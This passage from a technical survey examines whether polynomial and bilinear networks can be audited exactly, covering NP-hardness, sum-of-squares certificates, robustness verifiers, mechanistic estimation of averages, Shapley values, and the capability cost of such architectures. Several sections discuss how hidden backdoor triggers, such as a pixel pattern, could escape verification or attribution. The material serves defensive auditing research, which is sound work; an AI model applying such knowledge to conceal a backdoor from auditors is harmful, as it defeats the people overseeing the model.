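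Raising the degree also makes maximisation hard. Maximising a cubic over a sphere amounts to finding the rank-one tensor closest to a symmetric third-order tensor, which Hillar and Lim showed to be NP-hard.

With two bilinear layers, the output has degree four, and even deciding whether it can be negative is NP-hard. Suppose we want to split the whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums, which is another NP-hard problem. Two layers with n + 1 neurons each can compute

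y = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)² + (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)²

The output y is zero only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1 and the numbers with a plus sign have the same sum as those with a minus sign. If we subtract a small enough positive constant from y, the result can be negative exactly when an equal split exists. A fast, general test for negative outputs would therefore solve the splitting problem, although trained networks may be easier to test than these constructed ones.

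### Sum-of-squares certificates

The rearranged formula for the margin is an example of a sum-of-squares certificate. To prove that a polynomial never falls below a number γ, we write the polynomial as γ plus a sum of squares. If the inputs are restricted, we can also add terms that are never negative for the permitted inputs, such as 1.24(1 − p² − q²).

A certificate may prove less than the truth. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between two groups. The number of such edges equals

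9/4 − ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − ¼[(1 − x₁²) + (1 − x₂²) + (1 − x₃²)]

so it is at most 2.25 anywhere in the box. No certificate of this form, with squares of linear expressions and constant multipliers, gives a smaller limit. Allowing squares of higher-degree expressions closes the gap, but it makes the calculation larger.

A computer can search for the squares by putting the coefficients in a matrix. Take

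y = x⁴ − 2x² + 5

and let z be the list (1, x, x²). Then y − γ = zᵀGz, where G has the rows (5 − γ, 0, −t), (0, 2t − 2, 0) and (−t, 0, 1). We can choose t freely, because x² can come either from 1 times x² or from x times x. If G has no negative eigenvalues, its eigenvectors give the squares. This requires t ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 5 − t². Choosing t = 2 proves only that y ≥ 1, since y = 1 + (x² − 2)² + 2x². The best choice is t = 1, which gives y = 4 + (x² − 1)² and the true minimum of 4.

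Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, performs this search when there are many unknowns, in time polynomial in the size of G. But G grows quickly, because it has one row for each entry in the list z, which for a polynomial of degree 2k contains every product of up to k inputs.

| Inputs | Rows for one layer | Rows for two layers | Rows for three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 1,001 |
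| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | about 4.6 million |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | about 16 billion |

For two layers and 784 inputs, G has about 48 billion distinct entries. Sparse methods can leave many of these out, but this usually loosens the bound.

Researchers also use these tools on ordinary networks. A number z equals ReLU(s) exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0, which are all polynomial conditions. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) expresses the robustness check for a ReLU network with one hidden layer exactly, as a quadratic problem with quadratic constraints. Smooth activations take more work. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses sums of squares to check quadratic constraints on activation functions, and replaces functions that aren't piecewise polynomial with a polynomial plus an error bound. A bilinear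 layer doesn't need the conditions for each neuron or the approximation, but the remaining problem can still be NP-hard.

### Searching the box piece by piece

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first verifier built for polynomial networks. The networks it verifies multiply a running list of numbers by new weighted sums at each step, so the degree rises by one per step instead of doubling. The verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the box of allowed inputs into smaller boxes and discards those where it can prove the margin is positive. If ordinary optimisation finds an input with a negative margin, the network isn't robust.

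The proof for each box needs a lower bound on the margin g. Abad Rocamora and colleagues get one by adding a term for each input zᵢ, which ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ:

g(z) + α · Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ)

Inside the box, every added term is zero or negative, so the new function is never larger than g. If α is big enough, the new function is also convex, so any local minimum the optimiser finds is a global minimum. For z₁z₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, α = ½ is enough and gives ½(z₁ + z₂)² − 1, whose minimum of −1 is also the minimum of z₁z₂. In general the two minima differ, but halving every side of the box makes the largest possible difference four times smaller.

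The next table gives results for networks of degree two with 16 hidden units, tested on the first 1,000 images of each dataset. Each pixel could change by up to 0.013 of the full brightness range for MNIST, and by up to 1/255 for the colour photographs in CIFAR10 and STL10. Times are in seconds. Gurobi is a commercial optimiser.

| Dataset | Inputs | Correct | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided | Time | Gurobi's time |
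|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 961 | 890 | 71 | 0 | 1.8 | 15 |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 460 | 277 | 183 | 0 | 1.0 | 250 |
| STL10 | 27,648 | 362 | 113 | 246 | 3 | 3.6 | out of memory |

The verifier settled almost every case, even though optimising over a box is NP-hard in general. It showed that a change of one brightness level was enough to alter 40% of the correct CIFAR10 decisions.

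Convolutional networks of degree four were harder to verify. On CIFAR10 with changes of up to 1/255, Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed that the network classified between 45.5% and 46.7% of images correctly and robustly. When they doubled the allowed change, the range widened to between 16.5% and 30.5%. A simpler method, which tracks only the range of each intermediate number, verified no images on any of the networks in this comparison. It loses accuracy at every multiplication. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, it treats the two factors of x · x as unrelated and concludes only that the product lies between −1 and 1, even though x · x can't be negative.

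Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that their method doesn't scale to networks of high degree and is still far from verifying the best polynomial networks. Its certificates also cover only small changes to particular images, so they don't cover a backdoor trigger such as a black diamond, which changes a few pixels by a lot. An auditor who suspected a trigger in one corner of the image could let 25 pixels there vary over their full range and fix the rest. For one bilinear layer, this is a quadratic problem in 25 variables instead of 784, but the auditor would have to guess the right corner and repeat the check for other images.

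### How many candidates for the nearest boundary point?

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) starts from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes have equal scores. The largest safe radius around an input is the distance from that input to the boundary. If the boundary is smooth at the nearest point, the line from the input to that point meets the boundary at a right angle. This condition gives a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns, whose solutions give the candidates for the nearest point.

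Homotopy continuation finds all the candidates. The algorithm starts with a similar system whose solutions are already known, gradually changes it into the target system, and tracks each solution along the way. It has to track complex solutions as well as real ones, and then picks the real solution closest to the input. The number of complex solutions, called the Euclidean distance degree, therefore measures how hard the problem is.

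For networks that square each weighted sum, one hidden layer gives 2m solutions for almost all weights, where m is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. With 784 inputs there are at most 1,568, which fits with the trust-region problem being easy. A network with two hidden layers, each at least as wide as the input, has

2(3ⁿ − 1)

solutions for n inputs. This is 52 for three inputs and 118,096 for ten, but about 10³⁷⁴ for 784.

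Narrower layers reduce the count. With three inputs, a second hidden layer of two neurons lowers it from 52 to 36. Training can also lower it. When Alexandr and colleagues trained a small quadratic network on XOR with a penalty that favours simpler boundaries, the count fell from 4 to 2.

The largest examples are still tiny. Alexandr and colleagues computed the count for deep networks with at most five inputs. They also studied a simplified attention layer of degree three with up to ten input numbers. It had at most 1,155 solutions, compared with 3,069 for a general cubic with ten inputs, so the structure of attention made the problem easier. They describe scaling to much larger architectures as a central challenge.

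### Exact averages and their cost

Averages are easier to calculate than maxima for shallow networks, because the average of a polynomial depends only on the averages of its terms. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, as in the Gaussian metric, the average output of a bilinear layer without biases is the trace of its interaction matrix, and the variance is twice the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The output x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂² therefore has mean 2 and variance 20. For other input distributions, the mean and covariance of the inputs determine the exact average.

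An auditor may care more about how often the output exceeds some limit, which the mean and variance don't determine. By Chebyshev's inequality, an output with mean 2 and variance 20 exceeds 100 on at most about 0.2% of inputs, but the true proportion in this example is less than one in 100 million.

The exact average also becomes hard to compute in deeper networks. By Isserlis' theorem, the average of a product of four weighted sums with weights w₁ to w₄ is

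(w₁·w₂)(w₃·w₄) + (w₁·w₃)(w₂·w₄) + (w₁·w₄)(w₂·w₃)

If w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, and so are w₃ and w₄, the first term is zero. The remaining terms add up to the permanent of the matrix with rows (w₁·w₃, w₁·w₄) and (w₂·w₃, w₂·w₄). Similarly, the average of a product of 2n weighted sums can equal the permanent of any n × n matrix. A network with about log₂(2n) bilinear layers can compute such a product, so calculating the exact average of a network's output is #P-hard in general, as is reading the output's coefficients.

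### Estimating averages without running the network

The Alignment Research Center has studied how to estimate averages from the weights of ordinary networks. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how the distribution of numbers changes from layer to layer.

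The algorithm represents each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. There is an exact formula for how a weight matrix transforms cumulants, but not for how an activation function does, so the algorithm approximates the activation's effect and keeps cumulants only up to a chosen order. This cutoff is still needed with polynomial activations, because even the square of a Gaussian variable has non-zero cumulants of every order.

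Wu and colleagues proved their results for polynomial activations but ran their experiments mainly with ReLU. For random weights, a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, where n is the network's width. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, it was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for those with four. For networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

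The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. This would be very useful for finding rare triggers, but Wu and colleagues' results apply to untrained networks with random weights.

ARC explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would discard them. ARC suspects that the algorithm needs "advice" about which ones to keep, updated at each training step. In *Competing with sampling*, it conjectures more broadly that calculation from the weights can always do as well as sampling if it has enough information about how training produced the weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle.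 If someone has deliberately tampered with the network, Wu and colleagues think the algorithm would probably need to know how the attacker chose the weights. An auditor is unlikely to have that information.

Matching sampling on trained networks remains a long way off. ARC writes in *AlgZoo* that doing so for a particular trained model with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". Products are difficult to estimate even without training. ARC reports in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that it roughly matched sampling on several problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but not on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

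### Proofs about a trained transformer

Because estimates can be wrong, some researchers have tried to prove bounds on average performance instead. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had one layer of ordinary softmax attention and no MLP. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could check them all and compare the result with those of shorter proofs.

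The shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how the models work. Each model attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. One proof uses the fact that if a model is correct on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be correct on related sequences that mix those numbers. A shorter proof also replaces parts of the model with simpler approximations and assumes worst-case errors.

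| Proof | Proved accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check simple sequences | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Simplify the model further | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to test explanations, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter limit and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

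However, worst-case errors accumulate quickly in a proof. In these models, one matrix that determines attention is a product of several others and is very close to a simple matrix. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting limit useless. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical errors, which is close to ARC's approach.

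A proved accuracy of 95.31% also leaves room for a backdoor, because it allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences.

### Attributing an output to its inputs

Shapley values divide an output among the inputs that produced it. We start with every input missing, add them one at a time, and record how much each addition changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the change from adding it, averaged over all possible orders. To calculate it, we also have to decide how to represent a missing input, for example by setting it to zero.

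For n inputs there are n! orders, but with a polynomial we don't have to go through them. If missing inputs are zero, a term such as 4x₁x₂ appears only when both inputs are present. Each is the last to arrive in half of the orders, so they share the term equally. For a bilinear layer without biases, the Shapley value of input i is therefore

xᵢ · (Qx)ᵢ

where (Qx)ᵢ is entry i of the matrix Q times the input. In the example with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the input (1, 2) gives Qx = (5, 4), so the Shapley values are 5 and 8. They add up to 13, which is the output. If we replace missing inputs with random draws instead of zeros, the calculation needs only their means and covariances as well.

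The same rule applies at higher degrees, where each of the k different inputs in a term receives 1/k of it. But a deep network has too many terms to list. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied how the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on the model's structure. Their models take inputs with a limited number of possible values and represent the outputs for all combinations as one large tensor, built from smaller ones. They proved that the computation is #P-hard for arbitrary tensor networks. For tensor trains, where the smaller tensors form a chain, it takes polynomial time, and many processors working in parallel can make it much faster.

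The chain helps because the weight of each group of inputs in the Shapley formula depends only on the group's size. An algorithm can therefore move along the chain and keep a running count of the inputs present, without listing the groups.

Marzouk and colleagues also applied this to binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1. The problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so limiting the depth doesn't help. But if the width is fixed, they can convert the network into a tensor train and compute the values in polynomial time, however deep it is.

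These results don't carry over directly to stacked bilinear layers, because such stacks form trees, which Marzouk and colleagues leave to future work. The tensors also have different meanings, since each input has its own index in their models, while the global tensor of a bilinear stack uses the whole input once for every leaf of the tree.

Even exact Shapley values depend on how we represent missing inputs. If black pixels and missing pixels are both represented by 0, the formula xᵢ · (Qx)ᵢ gives every black pixel a value of zero. A black diamond that triggers a backdoor would then get an attribution of zero for the output it caused. Replacing missing pixels with values sampled from clean images could reveal the diamond's effect, but only if the auditor already had an image containing it.

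## What polynomial networks cost in capability

A developer who wants to analyse a network as a polynomial has to give up standard activation functions and softmax attention. In tests so far, the loss in capability has been small. Bilinear layers perform nearly as well as the best gated layers, and bilinear attention seems to need a few percent more training. But the largest models tested have about a billion parameters, and most of them keep at least one part that isn't polynomial.

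### Can polynomials approximate any function?

A classical theorem seems to count against polynomial networks. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019) states that networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) credits the general result for non-polynomial activations to Leshno and colleagues (1993).

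A polynomial network with a fixed number of layers can't approximate every continuous function to arbitrary accuracy, because adding neurons doesn't raise its degree. For example, a layer that sums squares has degree two even with a million neurons. Between −1 and 1, the best quadratic approximation of |x| is x² + ⅛, which has a maximum error of ⅛, reached at x = 0, ±½ and ±1. Widening the layer can't reduce that error. Adding layers raises the degree, but any fixed number of layers still limits it.

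Adding layers removes the limit. For |x|, the smallest possible error is roughly 0.28 divided by the degree. Each extra bilinear layer doubles the degree, so it roughly halves the error. The error is 0.125 with one layer, about 0.07 with two and less than 0.0003 with ten. Kidger and Lyons proved that networks with polynomial activations can approximate any continuous function if they are deep enough, even when every layer is narrow. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, a width of 796 is enough, compared with 795 for non-polynomial activations.

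*Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets* (2018) notes that a network with polynomial activations needs more and more layers to converge on the true function as the amount of data grows, whereas other networks can just become wider. This matters little in practice, because every real network has a fixed size and none can approximate all functions. The theorems also don't establish whether training will find a good approximation, so we have to compare trained models.

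### What bilinear attention gives up

Softmax attention can put almost all its weight on one token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives the first about 2.7 times as much weight as the other. If training enlarges the queries and keys until the scores are 20 and 10, the ratio rises to about 22,000. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that the difference between softmax and a rule that selects only the highest score shrinks exponentially as the scores grow.

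Bilinear attention, which multiplies two scores, can't sharpen its weights in this way. If both scores are 2 for one token and 1 for another, the weights are 4 and 1. Scaling up all the queries and keys multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 4. If 10,000 other tokens each had a weight of 1, the preferred token would receive only 0.04% of the total. To single it out, the network would have to bring at least one of the two scores close to zero for every other token.

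Softmax has practical limits too. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some theoretical designs rely on score differences that shrink as the text gets longer, so softmax could select the right token only with unrealistically large weights.

Bilinear attention also limits the rank of the attention pattern, the n × n matrix of weights between n tokens, because the product of two scores can be written as one dot product between longer lists. For example, the queries (1, 2) and (1, 1) with the keys (3, 1) and (2, 0) give scores of 5 and 2, whose product is 10. Multiplying every entry of one query by every entry of the other gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and doing the same with the keys gives (6, 0, 2, 0). The dot product of these two lists is also 10.

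If each query and key has d numbers, the longer lists have d² numbers, so the attention pattern has rank at most d², a limit that softmax attention doesn't have. For d = 128 the limit is 16,384. In a text with more tokens than that, one attention head can't make every token attend only to itself, because that pattern's rank equals the number of tokens.

The same rewriting makes bilinear attention faster on long texts. We can combine the long key lists with the values first and then multiply the result by each long query list, which avoids computing all n² weights. The work grows as nd³, compared with n²d for softmax, so bilinear attention needs less computation when n exceeds d². In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs puts the break-even point for d = 128 at 1,600 tokens, but his formulas give 16,384. At a million tokens, bilinear attention would need about 60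 times less computation than softmax.

### Bilinear layers in language models

Shazeer made the first broad comparison in 2020. He trained transformers with different types of MLP layer to fill in stretches of text deleted from web pages. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so he reduced their width from 3,072 to 2,048 neurons to keep the number of parameters and the computation equal. In the next table, ReGLU and GEGLU are gated layers that use ReLU and GELU in the gate. A loss 0.01 higher means that the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

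| Layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer beat all three ungated layers and the original GLU. It was 0.015 behind the best layer, about half the margin by which it beat ReLU. When shorter runs of the same design were repeated, their results typically varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the gap to the best layers is small but probably real.

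Shazeer then fine-tuned each model once on language-understanding tests. The bilinear model averaged 73.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 72.8 for ReLU and 74.6 for SwiGLU. It had the most exact matches on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and tied with ReLU on GLUE. He described these results as noisy.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) later confirmed the advantage of gating in models with 223 million parameters. A standard transformer reached a loss of 1.865, compared with 1.834 for GLU and 1.806 for SwiGLU.

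Pearce and colleagues measured more directly how much capability a model loses without the gate function. They trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, giving each layer type first the same amount of data and then the same training time.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

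SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. The difference almost disappeared when training time was equal, because the bilinear layer runs slightly faster. Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern at every model size they tried, but they note that more efficient code could change the comparison at equal training time.

All of these models kept softmax attention, so they measure the cost of only half the change.

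### Replacing attention as well

Riggs tested both changes in early 2026. He trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each model combined SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how much training each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. Bilinear attention performed slightly worse than softmax attention, and the model with both changes needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one. Riggs personally estimates, without a statistical calculation, that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

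He gives several reasons for the uncertainty:

- **Parameters.** The second set of queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters. As a fairer baseline, he tried another design that also uses two sets, called differential attention. Published results suggest that it should need about a third less data than standard attention, but in his tests it did 100% worse, perhaps because of a bug or poor settings.
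- **Speed.** Softmax attention ran much faster because it used a kernel, a piece of code optimised for the graphics processor, that bilinear attention lacked. Riggs assumed that both would take the same time per step with equally good code.
- **Tuning.** He started from training code that other people had tuned for softmax attention in a model the size of GPT-2 small. At that size, the polynomial variants did much worse.

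The results at the smaller size could mean that polynomial models catch up as they grow, but Riggs thinks it more likely that the existing settings favoured softmax. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and he leaves scaling laws to future work. He calls his design the second-simplest form of polynomial attention, after squaring a single score, and expects better ones exist.

The 4% figure doesn't include the cost of removing query-key normalisation, which is not polynomial.

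### Image recognition and games

Polynomial networks have a longer history in image recognition. In 2020, Chrysos and colleagues introduced Π-nets, which build polynomials from products and skip connections. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (2024) introduced MONet, which needs no activation functions, and reports that MONet outperforms modern transformers on a range of image tests. But MONet was less accurate than the best standard networks of similar size on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

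*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* closed this gap in 2026. It kept the general plan of two standard networks, ConvFormer and CAFormer, but replaced their activation functions with products. One of the resulting networks, CPolyNeXt, uses only convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The other, APolyNeXt, also uses attention. The next table compares models of similar size, including DTTN, another earlier polynomial network.

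| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONet-S | Products | 33 million | 81.3% |
| DTTN-B | Products | 36 million | 82.4% |
| ConvFormer-S36 | Activations | 40 million | 84.1% |
| CPolyNeXt-B | Products | 40 million | 84.7% |
| CAFormer-S36 | Activations | 39 million | 84.5% |
| APolyNeXt-B | Products | 41 million | 84.9% |

The largest models, with about 57 million parameters, also matched or beat their standard counterparts. The researchers trained their own networks differently, which could explain some of the advantage. But accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points when they put their polynomial modules for combining different parts of the image into CAFormer and kept its original training procedure.

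Putting activation functions back into the convolutional module lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The researchers suggest this is because GELU is nearly flat for most negative inputs, so it passes back little of the error signal during training. In a product, each factor scales the signal that reaches the other. Their design suits products, so the result doesn't show that activations are harmful in general.

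These networks still divide by input-dependent numbers when they normalise. The researchers also trained versions in which those numbers become constants after training, leaving only additions and multiplications.

| Model | Parameters | With normalisation | Fully polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPolyNeXt-T | 6.4 million | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| APolyNeXt-T | 6.5 million | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 26 million | 83.9% | 82.7% |

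The best earlier fully polynomial network had scored 77.7%. In these tests, removing input-dependent normalisation lowered the score by between 1.2 and 2.9 points, while removing the activation functions did not lower it.

The accuracy also came from great depth. The networks have up to nearly 200 layers, and at the same number of parameters, deeper and narrower versions did better than wider ones. This depth makes them slower than ConvFormer and CAFormer. It also makes them harder to audit, since a stack of 100 bilinear layers has degree 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

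Game-playing networks also provide some evidence. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) replaced the activations in convolutional networks with bilinear layers. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to train the networks on ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. The bilinear networks performed about as well as the standard ones.

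### Models that run on encrypted data

Much of the work on polynomial networks comes from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a network on data it can't read, but the common schemes support only addition and multiplication, so researchers replace each activation function with a polynomial. *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) surveys the options, which include fixed polynomials, polynomials whose coefficients change during training, and polynomials fitted with the Remez algorithm, which minimizes the largest approximation error.

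Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, applied this idea to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced the exponential in softmax with a power, so that a token with score xⱼ receives the weight

xⱼᵖ / (x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)

where p is an even number. Higher powers give sharper attention. If one score is twice another, its weight is 16 times as large for p = 4 and 4,096 times as large for p = 12. In their tests, models with higher powers attended more to nearby tokens.

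The team started from Pythia, a family of language models, and continued training with the new attention. They then trained the model to keep the inputs to its remaining non-polynomial parts within a narrow range. Finally, they replaced those parts with polynomials that are accurate within that range.

On eight standard tests without worked examples in the prompt, the original model averaged 53.9% and the polynomial one 52.9%. With five examples, the polynomial model did worse on six of the eight tests. The largest drop was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.7%. The continued training may have helped the polynomial model, since the team compared it with published scores for the original.

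Zimerman and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch. Softmax attention usually did better, but most of the gap closed by the end of training, and both kinds of attention improved similarly with model size. This is the closest thing to a scaling study among these experiments, but it compares only the attention, not a fully polynomial model.

Running a model on encrypted data remains slow. The team tested this only with a 70-million-parameter model, which took 93 seconds to process 128 tokens on one high-end graphics processor. Its top prediction matched the unencrypted version's in 99 of 100 samples. The team has not yet fully evaluated how well its models generate text.

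These models are less convenient to audit than bilinear ones. The replacement polynomials can have a high degree, and they approximate the original functions only within the chosen range. An unusual input could push a value outside that range, where the polynomial may grow very quickly. The audit would then have to cover behaviour that the original model never had.

### Why training can become unstable

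The rapid growth of stacked products also makes the training signal unstable. If five layers each square a single number, the output is x³². The slope of this function, which determines how strongly training adjusts the earlier layers, is 1.2 at x = 0.9, 32 at x = 1 and about 610 at x = 1.1. A small change in the numbers inside the network can therefore make the training signal almost disappear or become extremely large.

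A function has a global Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance s never changes the output by more than Ks. For ReLU, K is 1. The function x² has no such constant because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Bilinear layers generally have none for the same reason.

Like bilinear layers, SwiGLU layers have no global limit on how fast their output can change with the input. Swish(z) is close to z for large positive z, so the layer multiplies two growing sums. Bilinear layers therefore share this property with the gated layers in many current language models. Any limit on the rate of change must specify a range of inputs. For one bilinear output without biases, the slope at inputs of length up to r is at most 2r times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix that defines the output.

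*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* describes several ways to keep training stable. The most important is to multiply each layer's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the layer's input:

y = x + s · f(x)

The number s starts out smaller in deeper layers, which keeps them from amplifying the signal too much early in training. After training, s is a constant, so it can become part of the weights and the network stays polynomial. Using multipliers that started at 1 instead lowered accuracy by 12.8 points. Giving each block of layers the outputs of the previous two blocks, instead of only one, raised accuracy by another 0.6 points.

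The polynomial networks also needed smaller batches of images and stronger measures against overfitting. They weren't unusually sensitive to the choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. They lost only 0.2 to 0.4 points of accuracy with ConvFormer's optimiser, while ConvFormer's accuracy fell to about 6% with theirs.

Language models have similar problems. Raising attention scores to a high power can produce numbers too large or too small for a computer to store accurately. Zimerman and colleagues avoid this by first dividing all the scores by the largest absolute score. In a test with 32 layers, this closed about a third of the gap to softmax. They could not train a model of that depth with an earlier form of polynomial attention, possibly because it did not normalise the scores.

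### Converting a trained language model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so it would help if developers could convert existing ones. Many language models use SwiGLU, which differs from a bilinear layer only in its gate function:

Swish(z) = z · σ(βz)

where σ is the sigmoid. In these models β is usually 1. If we lower it to 0, the sigmoid always equals ½ and Swish(z) becomes z/2. The layer is then bilinear, apart from a factor of ½ that we can include in the weights.

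In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They set β to 0 at once in one run and lowered it gradually in another. After about 105 million tokens of further training, both runs reached the same loss.

Their later paper includes a baseline that received the same further training but kept its gate. This time they lowered β over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the baseline's, so it gave the correct token about 5% less probability on average. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and the team expects longer training to reduce it further. They used only about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training, on a single graphics processor.

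The conversion changed only the MLPs. The model still had softmax attention and normalisation, so it was not a polynomial as a whole. It was also no longer the same model, so an audit of it could miss a behaviour that the further training had removed but the original still has. Conversion therefore makes most sense if the developer intends to deploy the converted model.

### How large are the models tested so far?

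The answer depends on how much of the model has to be polynomial.

| Model | Parameters | Polynomial parts | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimerman and colleagues' language model | 1.4 billion | All, after approximation | None |
| Converted TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | MLPs | Attention, normalisation |
| Riggs's language models | About 500 million | MLPs and attention | Normalisation |
| Fully polynomial CPolyNeXt-S | 26 million | All | None |
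| Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' language model | 2.9 million | All up to the last step | Final division |

The largest model has 1.4 billion parameters, and Zimerman and colleagues call it the largest polynomial model trained to date. But its polynomials imitate standard components, and its size alone would make most of the exact methods impractical. The model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues analysed as a whole is almost 500 times smaller.

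The evidence therefore supports a small performance penalty at up to about a billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether the penalty stays small in much larger models. Riggs doubts that developers would use polynomial networks for their most advanced models if the penalty were around 50%. He suggests that smaller networks built for a single task could still be worthwhile where reliability matters more than general ability.

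### Approximating a network without retraining it

An auditor who can't change a network can approximate it with a polynomial. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial with the smallest average squared error, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The formulas cover gated layers and MLPs with one hidden layer, and they use the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs.

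A single ReLU shows how this works. Suppose its input z follows the standard Gaussian distribution. The best straight line has a slope of ½, because ReLU has slope 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. This line explains 73% of the variation in the output. The best quadratic is

0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z²

with rounded coefficients, and it explains 97%. But the approximation becomes much worse for inputs that are rare under the assumed distribution.

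| z | ReLU(z) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.1 |
| −10 | 0 | 15.1 |

For large inputs, the quadratic's error grows with the square of z. The high average accuracy doesn't reveal this, because a standard Gaussian variable almost never reaches 10. Someone looking for a hidden trigger might care most about these large inputs.

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits. For inputs, they used a mixture of Gaussians, one per digit, with means and covariances matching those of the real images. Quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on samples from this mixture. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear approximation became much less accurate while the quadratic one lost little accuracy, which suggests that the network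 was mostly learning quadratic features then.

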